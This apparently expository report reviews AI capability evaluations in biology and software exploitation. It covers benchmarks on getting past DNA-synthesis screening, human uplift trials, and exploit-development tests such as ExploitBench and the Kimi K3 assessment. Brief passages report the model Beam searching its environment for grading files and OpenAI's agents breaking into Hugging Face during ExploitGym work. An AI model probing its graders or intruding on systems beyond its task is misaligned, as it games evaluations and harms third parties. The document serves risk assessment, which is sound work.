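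In World-Class Biology, a jury of three AI models marks the written answers against an expert's rubric, and the majority decides. The jurors were Kimi K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and a compressed version of GLM-5.2, all of which were also among the models tested. If models tend to give higher marks to answers like their own, the marks could be too high for the jurors and closely related models, although the majority vote limits the effect of any one juror.

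These results are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic tested several versions of its model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test, so its figures are closer to the model's full ability. Reflection AI's are closer to what an ordinary user would get, because it averaged over three runs and counted any refusal on the multiple-choice sets as a wrong answer.

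### Agent tasks in computational biology

*ABC-Bench* (2026), short for Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, tests whether agents can carry out biological work on a computer, not just answer questions about it. It sets three tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments that will join up correctly, and getting past DNA-synthesis screening. Every agent in the study did better on all three than the median human expert who attempted them, though the agents were weaker where a task required new reasoning and not just published methods. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. These experiments are stronger evidence than a score from a computer check, but they cover only the robot task.

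The fragment-design task is close to saturation. Reflection AI gave each model ten targets and three attempts at each, with automatic checks and no partial credit. Three of the 13 models succeeded in every scored attempt, and 11 solved all ten targets at least once. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 scored attempts, or 82 percent. Reflection AI excluded two more attempts that ran out of time; counting them as failures would lower Beam's result to 77 percent. Beam also searched its environment for files that might reveal how the task was graded, but found nothing useful.

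Models are less reliable at evading DNA-synthesis screening. Kimi K3 had the highest average score in Reflection AI's comparison, 46.2 percent. Beam averaged 27.9 percent, but 51.6 percent when only its best attempt at each target counted. The higher figure is more relevant for a determined user who can try several times. However, AI models judged the attempts and nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores don't measure how often a model would get past a real company's screening.

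Anthropic scores its own version of the task differently. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on seven of ten targets, short of the ten that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its lower level of concern. The company doubts that differences between models on this test would carry over to the real world. Ten out of ten is a rather high threshold for low concern, since an attacker would need only one success.

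Anthropic's other agent tests are two long virology tasks that it developed with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. They assess whether an agent can plan a complex process from beginning to end. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task and 0.872 on the other.

Scientists also use specialised models trained on genetic data, and question sets written for chatbots do not measure what these models can do. The 2023 order set a lower computing threshold for these models than for general-purpose ones. Hindustan Times reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used two such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that kill bacteria.

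### OpenAI's precautionary designation

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on VCT, outscoring 94 percent of the virologists on questions in their own fields. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below its High threshold for biology that month.

Three months later the company treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry. It turned on the safeguards for that level, but said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

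### Anthropic's findings on known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. The company treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 as a precaution. In July, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 had passed the threshold. The model's scores on VCT and the two long virology tasks support the decision, but the main reason was that Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that Anthropic already treated this way. The precaution goes back at least to May 2025, when the company could not rule out a similar level of help from Claude Opus 4. A model can evidently be subject to CB-1 safeguards even when Anthropic thinks the actual uplift is small. In June 2026,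 the company still judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

Those safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Hindustan Times reported that the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an update in August cut false alarms by about 85 percent. Anthropic explained at the time that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

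CB-2 is harder to judge. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached it but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on two automated tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The tests used unpublished data so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. In one, the model received RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property, and had to predict the values for other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Opus 5 had a higher average than three quarters of them on both parts. Each attempt was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments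 that models process), so higher limits might have raised the score.

In the other test, Opus 5 had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would still assemble correctly. Anthropic set the threshold at the performance of a specialised protein model used in a simple way, and Opus 5 passed it by reasoning alone. The test had no human baseline.

Opus 5 therefore passed Anthropic's first mark on both CB-2 tests. The company still concluded, based on how the model behaved in longer projects, that it had not reached the threshold. In one experiment, models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work.

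This is useful evidence about the model working alone, but it comes from three runs, and the threshold concerns a team that uses the model. Competent scientists would notice that an agent had been silent for hours and restart it. The experiment would have been more convincing if people had supervised the model as a real team would.

Anthropic also ran no expert red-teaming or human trials on Opus 5, because it judged the model no stronger than Mythos 5. The finding for Opus 5 thus depends partly on the earlier one for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, similarly compares that model with Mythos 5.1. It reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists an update to the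 threshold for novel weapons, so the July and September findings may have applied different versions.

Reflection AI reached a milder conclusion about Beam. It rated the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", although Beam beat the expert reference on all four question sets. The company had compared Beam with other open models, several of which scored about the same. If it meant that Beam adds little to what people can already download, the rating may be right. But that baseline moves as new models are released, so the rating would not show increases that add up from one model to the next.

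### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, largely in computing, model credits and access to their models. The announcement, reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will first build tools to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will also help its partners test these products faster, but the announcement mentions no tests of AI models.

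Hindustan Times described a broader purpose for the lab, which includes making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text promises research on risks that AI makes possible, so the lab may test models later. For now, that work belongs to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that regularly evaluates leading models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported that the institute received extra funding in the same announcement. If the Biosecurity Lab evaluated models, it would be judging the products of two companies that provide up to two thirds of its initial support.

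## Biological weapons: trials with human participants

Models now outscore virologists on questions about laboratory work, but a high score does not show that a model makes a beginner more capable. Uplift trials measure this directly by comparing the success rates of participants who attempt a task with AI and others who attempt it without. Few such trials exist in biology, and the two most informative, both published in February 2026, seem to contradict each other.

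### How an uplift trial is built

The largest laboratory trial so far is the one that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe its design in detail. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the actor in the threat model. Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates and half had a background in a biological subject, so they were probably better prepared than an average member of the public. They worked for an hourly wage and a completion bonus, so they may have been less determined than a real attacker.

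Every participant then took a four-hour course in using AI. Nobody yet knew who would be in which group, so the course could not create a difference between the groups.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, so that the keener or more skilful people would not end up mostly in one group. The draw used a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check it. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. Four people in the internet group later admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

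Active Site's stand-in tasks for building a virus used harmless materials and did not form a complete procedure. Participants received a goal, an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant items, and had to work out the method themselves.

Participants know whether they are using AI, but the people who grade their work don't have to know. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the groups' samples together before the assessors saw them.

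Finally, the researchers publicly register a primary outcome before the trial begins, because a trial produces many measurements and some may look significant by luck. If 20 independent measurements are each tested at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their primary outcome. They later changed their statistical test and lowered one success threshold, but before they learned which group each participant was in.

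### What happened in the laboratory

The trial lasted eight weeks and had 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site published the success rate for each task alongside the main result.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
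| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76 percent of the time.

AI probably helped with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier, although the difference in success rates was not quite significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80 percent to 63 percent) and significant. However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one such result is only suggestive.

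They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a small early lead is counted again at later steps.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The main result is compatible with no uplift, but also with a fair amount of it. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

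n = (a + b)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

As before, p0 is the success rate without AI and p1 is the rate with it. The value of a depends on how strict the significance test is, and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The value of b depends on the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80 percent power.

If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762, and the squared difference is 0.066² = 0.00436. This gives 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, but it would still have required about 250 people per group.

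The researchers' plan was reasonable given what was known beforehand. Based on pilot work, they expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rate seen in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, meaning a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 percent.

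The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That range includes a doubling, though towards the upper end, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they devised this analysis after seeing the data, it deserves less weight than a registered one. Still, it gives the best single estimate from the trial and makes a threefold uplift from mid-2025 models look unlikely.

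### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Many people took the result to confirm that the need for tacit knowledge, which a model cannot easily pass on in words, protects against misuse. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn laboratory work by watching it.

The transcripts suggest another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA assembly task in November 2026 for SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct pieces and only 12 went on to succeed, so the obstacle seemed to be bench skills.

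But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 participants used an incorrect combination in their final attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, or 41 percent. The original coding implied a success rate of 21 percent.

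If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 32 percent of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. The 32 percent figure is an optimistic upper limit, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also blamed the advice. He told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

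The distinction matters for predicting what newer models will do, because better models can correct wrong advice more easily than they can make up for a novice's poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. But nobody has yet shown that novices who receive these better answers succeed more often.

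Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks, and everyone had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would first have to set up.

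### Novices at a computer

The second trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions, switching between AI and internet-only access from task to task. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer tasks with either AI or internet-only access throughout.

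AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
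|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given here |

With AI, novices overtook the experts on both virus-related tests but not on general molecular biology, and the two incomplete rows do not affect this pattern. AI made no significant difference on one long virology task, probably because Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper.

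The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent. Some participants evidently overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. People in the AI group were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time.

Model quality does not explain why the two trials differ, because both used largely the same generation of models. Nor do safeguards, since the laboratory group had fewer restrictions. (Even so, about 90 percent of the AI users in the computer trial gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.)

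The trials differed mainly in what counted as success. A participant in the computer trial could succeed by passing on a correct answer from the model, whereas one in the laboratory had to turn many answers into physical work, and one error could ruin weeks of it. The internet was also a better alternative to the model in the laboratory, because videos demonstrate laboratory techniques well, while the virology questions were deliberately written to have answers that are hard to find online.

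An effect was also easier to detect statistically on the computer trial's shorter questions, because each of the ten people who answered them worked through many, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome was a single yes or no per person. But another ten people might have used the models better or worse. The computer trial is strong evidence that AI helps novices solve biological problems on a computer, but it provides little evidence about what they could then make.

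### Trials that grade written plans

In a third type of trial, people plan an attack on paper and experts grade the plans. The first of these trials are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2024 study, RAND assigned 15 small teams to work with or without the models available in summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). OpenAI's study of the same year involved 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom were given GPT-4. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was significant.

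Anthropic's first trials were smaller still, with as few as eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 2025, the company tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The uplift was large enough to contribute to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Later that year, people with PhD-level training scored about twice as high on a virus reconstruction problem with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

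Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, also helped people with training. In Anthropic's trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those using AI earned an average of 64 percent of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37 percent for those using only the internet. The difference was significant, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

Amazon ran a far larger trial on an unnamed model before its release. Gupta and colleagues report that 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including 139 in biology. Some worked without AI, some had it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The biology plans showed no material uplift, and only the radiological plans met the study's standard for it. Amazon added safeguards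 in response, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

That standard was demanding. AI had to improve the same measure significantly, and by at least a tenth of its range, for both new and revised plans. For an estimated chance of success, that is ten percentage points. The more sceptical panel of graders gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. A rise from 1 to 3 percent would triple the chance but fall far short of the standard. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, had more room to show uplift and did not, so the finding of "no material uplift" is still reassuring, though it does not rule out a smaller uplift.

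### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict Active Site's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
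|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 people are too few to be sure. Their error about the internet group also matters, because if specialists overestimate what novices can do without AI, their threat models may start from the wrong baseline.

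The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. They then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. With this fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

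The forecasters may have expected a fivefold uplift to only double the risk because they thought most of the risk came from other sources, such as laboratory accidents and trained attackers. If a third of the 0.3 percent came from novices and grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 percent. A striking trial result might also have changed their view of what AI could do for experts.

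These numbers are opinions about a rare event, and they varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The estimated link between uplift and outbreaks is most useful as a rough guide to how seriously informed people would take a future result.

### Novices or trained people

Critics argue that novice trials test the wrong people. Someone with training asks better questions and notices bad answers, so a new model is likely to help that person before it helps a novice. By the time novices succeed in a trial, skilled users may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers have also included people with scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had such members, and the FBI concluded that a senior army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

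The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, and that the same small share of each group wants to carry out an attack. Novices would outnumber trained attackers by about 1,500 to one. If each trained attacker had a 30 percent chance of success, novices would cause as many successful attacks if each had a 0.02 percent chance. No feasible trial could distinguish 0.02 percent from zero, so trials alone cannot show which group adds more to the total danger.

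Trials with human participants could settle who benefits from AI first, but the evidence so far is thin. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though not significantly. Anthropic found clear uplift among biologists and Amazon found none among non-experts, but the two companies used different models, tasks and standards. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but this was a weak test because all the participants were close to being novices. The critics' case for testing trained people as an early warning remains persuasive, because it depends only on skilled users benefiting sooner, not on their causing more harm overall.

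Trained people are harder to compare because their skills vary so much. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and so serves as their own control. But the tasks must be equally difficult, and people who use AI first may carry what they learned into the second task.

Apparently nobody had published a laboratory trial of either group with 2026 models by early November 2026. The forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much the models' advice had improved, so the figures may be too low. A repeat of the same size would test the predictions poorly, because 7 percent of 77 people is about five, one more than completed the tasks in 2025.

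A better repeat of the trial would need more participants, or tasks that more of them can finish in the time available. According to METR, most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, so testing another model is comparatively cheap once the participants are there. Active Site intends to repeat its trial and thinks it could extend the method to PhD students.

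## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

A model can advise a novice on laboratory work, but a person still has to carry it out. In software exploitation, an agent can search a program for a flaw, check whether the flaw is real and write an exploit on its own, so testers can watch it perform the dangerous task itself.

The reporting clause combined two abilities, discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. A third ability, proving that a suspected flaw is real, comes between them. A model can be good at one and poor at the next, so evaluators need to grade each one separately.

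### Finding, proving and exploiting a flaw

A model's report of a flaw may be wrong, so testers need to measure both recall, the share of the real flaws that the model reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. For example, if a program has 20 flaws and a model files 50 reports, 15 of them correct, its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 30 percent. The program's maintainers would have to read 35 false alarms to get 15 useful reports.

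Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so testers can measure recall only on flaws they already know about or have planted. To measure precision, someone has to check whether the reported flaws are real. Published results often give only one of the two measures. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in tests by XBOW, a company that sells AI-based security testing, GPT-5 missed 40 percent of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent. That is a large gain in recall, but the figures don't show how many false alarms either model raised.

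To prove a flaw exists, the model supplies a proof of concept, an input that makes the program fail. A computer can grade this step. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs each input on the versions of the program from before and after its developers repaired the flaw. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are added checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. If both crash, the input has probably triggered a different flaw, and the attempt counts as a failure.

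A crash usually lets an attacker do little more than stop the program. An exploit has to achieve something further, such as reading protected data or running the attacker's own code. Some tests hide a random string that only a successful attacker should be able to read. *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 exploitation tasks, uses this method for its browser tasks. (OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI confirmed.)

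Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that a model might reach such a secret through a feature that is not available in a real browser. Their grader instead checks for proof of control: the exploit must perform a set action with a value that changes every time, and it must succeed in all three rounds. This rules out lucky and memorised answers, but it gives no credit for an exploit that works two times in three, which might be good enough for a real attacker.

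### Cheaper and faster attacks

Skilled people could do all of this before AI, so the concern is mainly that AI could make it cheaper and faster. Wang and colleagues cite research in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

The speed at which attackers can write an exploit matters most just after developers publish a patch, because the changed code shows where the flaw was and many users have not yet installed the fix. If half of all users install a patch within a week, an attacker who needs a day to write an exploit will find most users still exposed, while one who needs a month will find few.

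ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the agent the patch and a description of the flaw. All 41 of its flaws are in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. It had three runs at each flaw, at an average of about $204 per run. The total is 41 × 3 × $204, or about $25,000, which is roughly $1,400 for each flaw exploited. The bounty doesn't measure what it would cost to pay a person to write the exploit, and the model's price may not cover what it costs to run. Even so, an attacker could afford to try every new patch at that price.

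Cheaper models might also be dangerous because users can afford to give them more time. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that this can let them overtake the leading models. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

However, repeated attempts are often not independent. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), agents that failed a task once usually failed again because they repeated their mistakes. Varying the attempts may help more than repeating them. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, the four together solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

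### The main tests

Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2024, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which players attack small programs built for the purpose. At first, the best model solved fewer than one in five without hints. By 2026, leading models solved practically all of them, so Cybench is saturated.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) has 40 tasks in which an agent attacks a copy of a real web application in an isolated environment. Each task is based on a publicly catalogued flaw with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the results over time. In March 2025 agents exploited at most 10 percent of the flaws when they had to find them and 12.5 percent when they were given a description. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the tasks. That figure may be too high because OpenAI used the first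 version of the test, in which an audit had found grading problems that later versions corrected.

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and typically several hundred thousand lines of source code, and has to write a proof of concept. GPT-5 succeeded on 22 percent of a 300-task sample in 2025. Anthropic reported 83 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026, which leaves little room to measure better models. The test covers only flaws that sanitizers detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at finding mistakes in a program's logic.

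ExploitBench comes closest to testing a complete attack. It records 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, so it shows where a model gets stuck. Each run is limited by turns (300) rather than by cost or time, so that slow or expensive models are not at a disadvantage. Lee and Brumley tested nine models in a plain harness in spring 2026. For five of those models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs.

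| Model | Triggers the flaw | Gains some control inside V8's protective barrier | Gains control beyond the barrier | Runs its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

A test that stopped at a crash would have understated the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They would have scored 90 percent and 66 percent, but Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. The harness also made some difference, and no single harness suits every model. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. Occasional prompts to keep going raised GPT-5.5's count at the second stage in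 the table from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of Gemini's runs.

### How much it helps to be told the flaw

Accounts of these tests often leave out how much the agent knew at the start, which can affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4 percent of CyberGym's flaws when given a description of each flaw and 3.5 percent without one.

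In a more recent test by Shi and colleagues, agents have to repair 920 past flaws. In the easier version, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and a log of the crash. In the harder one, it receives only the code and the tools to build it, and must find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it, with a limit of 90 minutes and $10. These are GPT-5.4's results, with the number of tasks calculated from the percentages.

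| | Share of tasks | Tasks out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Told the flaw: repairs it | 87.1% | 801 |
| Not told: makes the program crash | 67.9% | 625 |
| Not told: also stops that crash with a patch | 66.2% | 609 |
| Not told: the program also still passes its tests | 65.9% | 606 |
| Not told: the patch also fixes the flaw the testers had in mind | 22.2% | 204 |

GPT-5.4's score fell from 87.1 to 65.9 percent when it had to find the flaw itself. Nearly all of the drop came from failed searches, because the model made a valid repair in 606 of the 625 cases where it had caused a crash.

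But in about two thirds of those 606 cases, the model had repaired a different flaw from the one the testers had chosen. The 65.9 percent figure is the one to use for judging whether a model can find any flaw in a program. It also more closely reflects the danger from attackers, who can often use whichever flaw they find. The 22.2 percent figure is a better guide to whether the model would have caught one particular flaw before somebody else did.

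The budget can affect scores as much as the information does. Claude Opus 4.6, which is more expensive to run, scored 37.9 percent on the harder version with the $10 limit and 62.6 percent without it. It is also not entirely clear what the agents knew. Under the paper's rules, they get no information about the flaw, but in its account of typical successful runs, they start from a description of it. If some agents did have a description, withholding it would lower scores by more than the results show.

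### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, was about to publish its weights. The joint report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), describes its findings as preliminary.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. On average, they exploited 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Its 32 percent therefore comes from credit for intermediate milestones.

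The institutes' charts show 95 percent confidence intervals, but the text gives no figures for them. They can be estimated roughly from the number of tasks. If a model's average score is p over n independent tasks, the standard error is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n). For Kimi K3 this is √(0.322 × 0.678 / 41), or 0.073, which gives an interval of roughly 18 to 47 percent. The same calculation gives 63 to 89 percent for the leading US models and 11 to 38 percent for GLM-5.2. The gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is too large to be chance, but its lead over GLM-5.2 could be. A model that scored zero on the 41 flaws could still have a true success rate of about 7 percent.

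The institutes also place models on a single scale of cyber ability. A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than that of the other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so refusals do not explain Kimi K3's lower score. A bigger limitation is that outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because the US models are unnamed (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

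The result is only partly reassuring. In May, the publicly available US models had succeeded only once between them at the last stage, hardly better than Kimi K3. Developing an exploit is also only part of an attack, and Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI tests such attacks separately from narrower cyber skills.

### Zero-days in real software

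Past flaws make convenient tests because the answers are known. AI systems now find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in widely used software, but *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) observes that most benchmarks don't measure this ability. Counts of zero-days are more realistic but harder to compare, because one count may cover suspected flaws, another crashes, and another flaws that a person has checked.

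Google's Big Sleep agent was one of the first AI agents to find previously unknown flaws in real software. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that the agent had found in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and a human expert checked each report before Google sent it.

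The US defence research agency DARPA used planted flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge that same month, so it could measure what share of them the competing systems found. Seven teams' automated systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

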